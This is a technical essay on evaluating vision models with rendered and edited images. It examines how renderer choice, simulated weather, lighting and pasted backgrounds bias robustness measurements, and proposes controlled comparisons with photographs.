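Tracker settings may matter even more in poor light. One common setting is the minimum detector confidence the tracker accepts. If dim light makes the detector slightly less confident, a strict threshold discards many cars that a lenient one keeps. In the 2016 training experiments, the best threshold was about 95% for MDP and 60% for DP-MCF. Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole result, since results for the turned cameras hardly changed under the same settings, but we can't rule it out for the smaller lighting effects.

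Changing the detector had a larger effect than changing the renderer. In the 2016 test, which used an older detector and nearly the same images as the old version, DP-MCF lost 7.8 points in rain and 45.2 in fog. In the 2020 test of the old version, it lost 29.8 in rain and 72.8 in fog. Neither rain figure therefore measures how much rain affects trackers in general. The difference between the tests is not evidence of a rendering error, because two detectors may also respond differently to real rain.

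With only five scenes, chance is also a concern. Cabon and colleagues give no scene-by-scene results for the altered tracking videos, but they do for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. In the new version, fog lowered the segmentation score by 18 to 31 points in four scenes and raised it by 17 points on the forest road. The average loss is 14.6 points, and treating the five scenes as a random sample gives a 95% interval from a loss of about 38 points to a gain of about 8.

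The same results show that a conclusion about one task may not hold for another. Morning light lowered the segmentation score by 15.5 points on average, about as much as fog did, but the same rendered mornings lowered the tracking score by only 0.9 points.

### Changes of sign in depth estimation

Another experiment avoids two of these problems. Cabon and colleagues ran SfmLearner, a network that estimates the distance to each part of an image, on two of the scenes. They used the same trained network throughout, without tuning it to each pair of videos. The error below is the average difference between estimated and true distance, as a fraction of the true distance.

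| Scene and condition | Error, old version | Error, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Scene 01, original | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| Scene 01, camera 15° left | 0.296 | 0.188 |
| Scene 01, camera 30° left | 0.354 | 0.203 |
| Scene 02, original | 0.157 | 0.226 |
| Scene 02, overcast | 0.187 | 0.169 |
| Scene 02, sunset | 0.189 | 0.162 |
| Scene 02, rain | 0.231 | 0.216 |
| Scene 02, fog | 0.274 | 0.275 |

On scene 01, turning the camera 15° to the left increased the error by half in the old version and slightly reduced it in the new one. The most likely cause is how the two renderers drew whatever came into view on the left, since the geometry was unchanged and neither a different meaning of "15°" nor different settings can explain the result. This is the clearest evidence in the two datasets that the choice of renderer can change a within-render contrast, but it comes from a single scene.

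On scene 02, overcast light raised the network's error in the old version and lowered it in the new one. The effects of sunset and rain changed sign in the same way. Most of the change came from the reference condition, the unaltered clone, where the error rose from 0.157 in the old version to 0.226 in the new one. The errors in overcast light were fairly similar (0.187 and 0.169). The error on the real video is 0.108, so here the newer renderer is further from reality than the old one. An artifact in the reference condition affects every contrast that uses that condition, and can make rain appear to reduce error.

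This also makes it harder to decide which version to trust. Cabon and colleagues trained detectors on the clones and tested them on other real videos. Tracking scored 60.6% with the old clones, 71.5% with the new ones, and 83.9% with the real originals. This is a good argument for the new version, whose images are evidently closer to photographs for that purpose. But the training clones all had the original lighting, so the improvement doesn't show that the new rain is closer to real rain.

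### What holds in both versions

Every lighting and weather change lowered tracking accuracy in both versions. Fog lowered it most, followed by rain, sunset, morning and overcast, and the order was the same in both versions and for both trackers in the 2016 experiment. Fog also increased the depth error in both scenes and both versions. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that dense fog is a greater threat to these systems than a low sun, at least for the fog in these two versions. The exact loss in fog is less certain, because only about 17% and 12% of the tracking score remained, which left little room for it to fall further.

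SfmLearner also estimates the camera's own movement, and the two versions agree closely on this task. In both, turning the camera 15° to the left increased the position error on scene 01 about tenfold, from 0.021 to 0.206. A network trained on images from a forward-facing camera probably learned to predict movement straight ahead, so it gets the direction of travel wrong when the camera is turned, however well the street is rendered. Contrasts that depend on geometry seem to survive a change of renderer better than those that depend on appearance.

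The size of the lighting effects and their rank relative to changes of camera angle both depend on the renderer. A tester with only the old version might have paid to collect more training video at dawn and dusk, which would probably have seemed unnecessary to someone with only the new version.

### Photographs under controlled light

Agreement between two renderers would not show whether an effect holds on photographs. Testing that requires changing real light while keeping the scene the same. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, did this in a dark room with two ceiling lamps, a camera and a large screen. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on the screen and photographed them with the lamps on and off under many camera settings, producing a dataset of 202,000 images called ImageNet-ES.

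With automatic exposure, switching the lamps changed the accuracy of four networks by between 2.4 and 4.4 points. With the camera's settings fixed manually, the largest change for each network was between 11.7 and 18.2 points. The effect of a change in light in real photographs therefore depends heavily on the camera. A renderer with fixed exposure may match a manual camera quite well but not a phone with automatic exposure, so an auditor has to state which camera the result applies to.

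*Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) is an extreme case of this. It tests four robot policies on a real arm, at the light level of their training and at about one-eleventh of it, in 80 trials altogether. The images from its two cheap cameras were barely darker in the dimmer light, so the results are better evidence about the cameras than about the policies.

ImageNet-ES can't replace an anchor for a 3D audit, because it consists of photographs of a screen, which gives off its own light. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may miss how light interacts with real objects. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduces a successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that these objects are printed pictures, photographed under six kinds of lighting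 instead of two. A print is more realistic than a screen but still flat, so moving the lamp brightens or dims the whole of a pictured mug without moving its shadow. The shadow is fixed in the print, much like the reflections that photogrammetry leaves in a scanned texture.

The prints would still be convenient for testing a renderer, because a flat picture needs no 3D model beyond a rectangle. A tester could reproduce the six lighting conditions and the camera settings, then compare accuracy on renders and photographs under each. Any change in the gap between the two accuracies would have to come from the simulated light or camera, since there would be no detailed mesh to introduce errors.

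For ordinary objects, an anchor for lighting is easier to make than one for pose. A camera on a tripod can photograph the same shelf at noon, at dusk and under a lamp, without anyone having to hold the objects in unusual positions. The tester should record the camera settings and the light level, and check how bright the images are.

### Simulated and real weather

Studies that directly compare simulated and real conditions come mostly from driving and robotics. For *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) generated driving scenes in the CARLA simulator and compared them with BDD100K, a large collection of real driving videos. They trained models on clear daytime images from each dataset and tested them in other conditions. They describe the drops in detection and segmentation performance as compatible between the two datasets.

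They report calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time has a calibration error of 30 points. The table shows this error for segmentation, using the simplest of three confidence measures.

| Change from clear daytime | Simulated | Real | Difference between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To overcast | 3.3 → 14.2 | 9.6 → 9.9 | 10.6 points |
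| To rain | 3.3 → 64.3 | 9.6 → 7.7 | 62.9 points |
| To fog | 3.3 → 48.8 | 9.6 → 9.7 | 45.4 points |
| To night | 3.3 → 64.7 | 9.6 → 48.6 | 22.4 points |

The last column gives the gap change in calibration error. Night made calibration much worse in both datasets, but rain and fog did so only in the simulator. With an ensemble, which averages several networks, the difference was 8.3 points for rain and 22.9 for fog. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some conditions are harder in the simulator, but stress that the three methods rank the same in both datasets. But on real images, the methods' average errors outside clear daytime range only from 17.5 to 18.4, so the methods are nearly tied.

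These differences reflect more than rendering error, because each model was trained on its own dataset, the streets are different, and "rainy" may mean a drizzle in one dataset and a downpour in the other. The comparison still shows how far a simulated weather effect can be from a real one with the same name.

The error can also go the other way. In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-based car detector on clear real images, then tested it on images of real bad weather and on clear images that software had altered to imitate it. The detector scored about 38.8 on unaltered images, judging by tests in which the software changed only the other sensors' data. The table shows how far the score fell from that level, using the three methods that altered the images.

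| Condition | Real drop | Simulated drops |
|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 13.6 points | 7.4 to 17.0 points |
| Moderate snow | 29.7 | 16.4 to 23.4 |
| Fog | 30.9 | 8.2 to 16.1 |
| Strong light | 16.3 | 7.3 to 23.3 |

For fog, every method showed about half the real drop or less. For light snow and strong light, the real drop lies within the range of the simulated ones, so the test can overstate or understate it depending on the method. The simulated images are altered photographs, not renders. The real bad weather was filmed on different drives, so part of the difference may come from harder traffic or more distant cars.

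Results from robot tests agree better, though mainly on how the changes rank. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which tests policies on real robots, lighting had the smallest effect of the factors examined and distracting objects the largest. In the simulated tests of *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025), lighting ranked fourteenth of 15 changes and distracting objects third. The paper suggests that the varied lighting in the policies' real training data may explain the small effect. But *Camera equalisation* cites another simulated benchmark in which lighting is among the most harmful changes, so results also differ between simulators.

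Sedlacek and colleagues also ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated trials with five kinds of change, and found a strong correlation between real and simulated progress on the tasks. This supports the simulator as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about a factor with a small effect, because differences in task difficulty can produce a high correlation even if the simulator gets the effect of light wrong. Small effects are also hard to measure. Each average came from 25 trials, and the typical shift was at least 0.12 for every visual change, on a scale from 0 to 1. If single trials vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, chance alone would produce shifts of about 0.11.

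Correlations across models have a similar limit. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares segmentation models on digitally altered images and on ACDC, a set of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Models that did well on one generally did well on the other, and the paper concludes that there is no need to collect real images in these conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern, including for simulated snow alone. A tester choosing between two segmentation models for winter driving could reasonably rely on this correlation, but would still need photographs of snow to predict how often the chosen model will fail.

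## Whether background changes can be isolated

In practice, other things change along with the background. In a rendered scene, the surroundings usually light the object as well. A tester can avoid rendering by cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another, but pasting leaves seams. A background still looks easier to isolate than a pose or a light source. Turning a chair exposes a different part of its mesh, and moving a lamp changes every highlight, but a tester can replace the surroundings without changing the chair's mesh, texture or pose. Any fault in the mesh or texture is then the same in both images and cancels.

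### Pasted backgrounds with a control

The clearest example of a control for seams involves no rendering. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) created ImageNet-9 by grouping part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and instrument, with 450 test images each. They cut out the objects with a program called GrabCut and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the Mixed-Same version, the background comes from a random image of the same class, so a bird appears where another bird was. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from an image of a random class and gives no clue to the label.

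Both versions have rough edges and small traces of the old background. Xiao and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between them the BG-gap. It therefore excludes any loss of accuracy that the editing causes equally in both. The table compares the BG-gap with the difference in accuracy between the unedited photographs and Mixed-Rand. Wide-ResNet-50x2 is a wider version of ResNet-50.

| Network and training images | Unedited | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap | Unedited minus Mixed-Rand |
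|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, all of ImageNet | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points | 34.9 points |
| EfficientNet-B0, all of ImageNet | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 27.8 |
| ResNet-50, all of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 19.9 |
| Wide-ResNet-50x2, all of ImageNet | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 22.8 |
| ResNet-50, nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | 20.7 |
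| Wide-ResNet-50x2, nine classes only | 97.2% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 | 19.2 |

Without the control, the two ResNet-50 networks would seem to rely on backgrounds about equally (19.9 and 20.7 points), but the BG-gap is more than twice as large for the network trained only on the nine classes. For Wide-ResNet-50x2, the two methods give opposite answers about which training set leads to more reliance on backgrounds.

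A separate test supports the BG-gap. Xiao and colleagues covered each object with a tiled strip of its background and asked the networks for the class anyway. Guessing gives 11%. ResNet-50 scored 17.8% after training on all of ImageNet and 43.6% after training on the nine classes. (Some of this may come from the size of the covered box, since a network trained on objects alone scored about 23% on such images.)

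Two well-known figures from the same study don't use the control. The first is that networks trained on unedited ImageNet-9 images needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. This counts images that a network got right in the unedited version and wrong in Mixed-Rand, so it includes errors caused by the editing. The second is that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class instead. Searching for the most damaging background may also select the most damaging seams.

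### What the control may leave behind

The BG-gap removes the effect of seams only if seams reduce accuracy equally in Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. This is the constant-gap assumption applied to editing instead of rendering. The faint green rim around a dog cut from a lawn hardly shows on another lawn but is obvious on snow. If mismatched seams reduce accuracy more than matched ones, the BG-gap overstates the effect of the background.

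The table roughly shows how badly the assumption would have to fail to explain the BG-gap. For the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy falls by 13.9 points from the unedited images to Mixed-Same. If editing causes that whole fall, it would need to do only 43% more damage in Mixed-Rand than in Mixed-Same to account for the entire BG-gap of 6.0 points. For the ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes, the fall is 6.4 points and the BG-gap is 14.3, so the damage would have to more than triple, which makes the second finding much more secure. Both thresholds are probably too low, because part of the fall is a real effect of background. For example, Mixed-Same can put a locomotive on a highway instead of tracks, because locomotives and trucks both count as vehicles.

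Traces of the old background bias the result in the opposite direction. A rim of water left around a fish helps the classifier more when the fish is pasted onto a city street than into another pond, so it raises accuracy more in Mixed-Rand than in Mixed-Same and makes the BG-gap too small.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on Mixed-Rand images, where the background gives no information about the object's class. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contain the right object, including the unedited one. The pasted objects therefore remain recognizable, even on a background of the wrong class. But this network was trained on thousands of images with seams around the pasted objects, and one trained on ordinary photographs may be more sensitive to them.

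### A graded test of mismatch

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) checked directly whether seams explain the loss by pasting objects onto backgrounds that ranged from a close match to a poor one. To make the backgrounds, they removed the original objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with an image-completion program, and kept only results that passed visual inspection. For the main experiment, they pasted cutouts from 918 classes onto 260 of these backgrounds, producing 953,862 images, and tested 35 models.

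The researchers measured mismatch using the classifiers' own weights. A classifier's last layer has a set of weights for each class, and these sets are similar for classes that the network treats as alike. The researchers defined the distance between two classes as one minus the cosine similarity of their weights, put the distances from ten networks on a common scale, and averaged them. For each background, they ranked all classes by distance from the class of the object they had removed.

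Accuracy fell with distance in every model. On average, it was 14.5 points lower for the 25 most distant ranks than for the 25 nearest. Since each background received both near and distant objects, a cluttered or dark background can't explain this by itself. Giving each background its own baseline in a regression left the slope nearly unchanged. Giving each cutout its own baseline reduced the decline to 9.9 points, so nearly a third of the original decline came mostly from harder cutouts appearing at greater distances.

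To test the effect of visible seams, Bersch and colleagues measured the jump in brightness and color across the object's edge in another 30,000 images. Adding these measurements to the regression changed the typical slope from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks, so visible seams explain almost none of the decline in this dataset. This makes seams a less likely explanation for the BG-gap, but the outlines in ImageNet-9 are probably rougher.

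The study also includes controls with no scene, in which the cutouts appear on plain black, plain white or random noise. These scored about 12 to 16 points below the original photographs, a difference that again mixes the loss of context with the damage from cutting. Bersch and colleagues similarly warn about comparing their pasted images with the originals, and base their main conclusion on differences among pasted images.

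They acknowledge that they can't fully separate mismatch in meaning from mismatch in appearance. An object from a bright beach still looks sunlit when placed in a dim hall, and a white dog may be hard to see against snow. Separate baselines for the object and the background don't capture problems that arise only when the two are combined. Ranking classes by distance in WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, or in CLIP's text encoder also produced quite different curves, so the steady decline depends on how image classifiers arrange the classes.

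Contrary to the average trend, accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, more often in human-made surroundings than in nature. An auditor who tries only two or three backgrounds could therefore find an effect in either direction.

### Matched pairs inside the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, also compared images in which only the background differs, but studied what happens inside the classifier. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto land or water. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the shortcut is known in advance. For each picture, they kept the bird's pixels, size and position and swapped in a background of the other kind. They also paired Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images that share a cutout.

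They ran the network on both images of a pair. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the internal values at the background's positions from the run on the swapped image into the run on the original, and let the network finish. This reproduced most of the change in the prediction in early layers but little in later ones, because information about the background had spread to other positions. In 86% to 93% of pairs from Waterbirds and a similar dataset of cars, copying the values permanently stopped working at some layer, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. Blanking out the background's positions in a late layer therefore does not reliably isolate the object, so the tester has to change the image instead.

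Wang and Lu's pairs are well matched. Automatic checks confirmed that the object had not changed, and they inspected 100 pairs from each editing method for halos, seams and leftover pieces, revising the method if more than 5% failed. But these pairs can't show how much backgrounds matter on average, because Wang and Lu kept only those in which swapping the background lowered the network's score for its original answer by a set amount. That filter suits their question about how a background's influence spreads. In an audit, it would exaggerate the effect of backgrounds and tend to keep pairs in which a bad seam had lowered the score.

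### Rendered surroundings that also light the object

Rendering avoids seams by computing the object and its surroundings together. For backgrounds, Leclerc and colleagues used panoramic photographs that record a very wide range of brightness. Blender used each panorama as both the visible scene and the light source, so a mug in a forest got green light from the leaves.

The researchers first rendered 16 objects in 20 of these environments, with random positions, orientations and sizes. ResNet-18's average accuracy on a gray pier was a fifth of its average accuracy in a factory yard. The background mattered much more for the orange and the lemon than for the tennis ball.

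They then rendered a coffee mug in 408 environments. Accuracy was highest in environments with tags such as "skies," "field" and "mountain," and lowest in those with tags such as "indoor," "city" and "building." This is the opposite of what we would expect if the network relied on context, because mugs are usually photographed in kitchens and offices.

Leclerc and colleagues suggest that the best backgrounds are clean and the worst are full of distractions. To check this, they measured complexity as the average output of an edge-detection filter run over the images, and found that accuracy was lower on more complex backgrounds. The network's second most common answer for a mug was "birdhouse" at a pond and "traffic light" on a sidewalk. Neither object was there, which suggests that the network does use context, though in these cases the context led it to name something other than a mug.

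Clutter may explain the result, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of light. A panorama of an open field has few edges and also surrounds the mug with bright, even daylight. An indoor panorama has furniture, and often a small window that lights one side of the mug and leaves the other dark. The measure of complexity also depends partly on light, since an edge filter responds more strongly to hard shadows and high contrast. A kitchen background may help the network recognize mugs, but by less than the indoor light hurts it.

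Whether the lighting should change with the background depends on the auditor's question. A forecast of accuracy outdoors should include the change in lighting, because a real mug in a meadow is also lit by the meadow. To check whether a model relies on the kitchen as a shortcut, the auditor needs to change the kitchen and keep the lighting the same. The physical check of 3DB doesn't help here, because it took place in a single studio.

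### Elephants on roads and in museums

*PUG* makes a stronger claim for one of its datasets, PUG: Animals, which contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations, for a total of 215,040 images. *PUG* argues that if a model recognizes an elephant on a road but not in a museum, the failure is "caused by the change in context background."

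Since the same elephant appears in both places, moving it to the museum did cause the failure on that pair of renders. But the "museum" setting changes several things at once. The museum's lamps replace daylight, the shadow under the elephant softens or disappears, and a gray animal that stood out against green trees may stand in front of a gray wall. Light isn't one of the listed factors, so combining them in every way still leaves each background with its own lighting. The companion dataset PUG: ImageNet does vary light, but only one factor at a time, so it has no images of the same background under several lights.

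A single failure might also disappear with a slightly different camera angle. PUG: Animals has 48 images of each animal on each background, so a tester can check whether the museum background lowers accuracy in general.

One experiment in *PUG* offers better evidence of a shortcut, although the paper doesn't present it that way. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on the animals in 50 of the backgrounds and tested it in the other 14, where it scored about 80%. With only 30 training backgrounds, accuracy was much lower. They then trained the network on every background, but showed only some of the animals in the held-out ones, and tested the other animals there. Accuracy fell, although it should have risen if unfamiliar light or scenery had been the only problem. The network had probably learned to associate those backgrounds with the few animals it had seen in them.

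This comparison holds the rendered scenes and their lighting constant and changes only which animals appear where in training. It also avoids the gap between photographs and renders, because both training and testing use renders. However, it requires retraining, which an auditor of a finished model usually can't do.

### Crossing background with light

An auditor of a finished model can vary light and background separately, because a renderer can use one panorama as the background and another to light the object. With two panoramas, this gives four kinds of image. Suppose a network gets the following results on rendered mugs.

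| Visible background | Kitchen light | Meadow light |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 60% | 68% |
| Meadow | 44% | 58% |

In the full table, replacing the kitchen with the meadow lowers the score by 16 points under kitchen light and 10 under meadow light, an average of 13. Switching from kitchen light to meadow light raises the score by 8 points in the kitchen and 14 in the meadow, an average of 11. The usual test changes both at once, comparing only the kitchen in its own light (60%) with the meadow in its own light (58%). The two effects nearly cancel, and the resulting 2-point drop suggests that the background hardly matters.

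The extra images have an artifact of their own. A mug with light from the left looks wrong in a room where the window is on the right. Suppose this mismatch costs m points in both of the mixed cells. It then makes the background effect m points too large under kitchen light and m points too small under meadow light:

[(60 − 44) + (68 − 58)] / 2 = [(16 − m) + (10 + m)] / 2 = 13.

The average background effect doesn't depend on m, but the difference between the two background effects, 16 − 10 = 6 points, does. That difference equals 2m if light and background don't otherwise interact, so a mismatch that lowers the score by 3 points would explain all of it. An auditor should therefore report the average background effect and be cautious about claiming that light and background interact. If the mismatch lowers the score more in one mixed cell than in the other, half of the difference between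 those two drops remains in the average.

The 13 points still combine the loss of the kitchen as a clue with any difference in clutter. To separate the two, the auditor can use several kitchens and meadows, some bare and some crowded, and compare those with similar clutter. A comparison with control objects, such as vases, would also remove the effect of clutter that makes every object harder to find. *PUG* provides some indirect support for this comparison. When the background changed, nine vision-language models' internal representations of different animals moved in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 would mean parallel). Much of the change is therefore common to all the animals, although this doesn't guarantee equal drops in accuracy.

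Poor contrast between one object and one background needs a different fix, because a white vase and a brown mug blend into different walls. Rendering both objects in the same set of colors would prevent one unlucky combination from deciding the result. Adding a plain gray background under each light would show how much the light matters when there is no scene to recognize.

All of these numbers come from renders, so the gap may still change with the background, for example if the renderer leaves out the mug's shadow on a kitchen table. A small set of real photographs for comparison is fairly easy to make. The auditor can photograph mugs in front of large prints of the kitchen and the meadow under each of two lamps, and render the same flat prints behind the same mugs. This gives four photographed cells and four rendered ones. The average background effect on renders minus the average on photographs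 estimates the gap change. Flat prints leave out the depth of a real room and the light its walls reflect, so the estimate covers only what the camera sees behind the mug.
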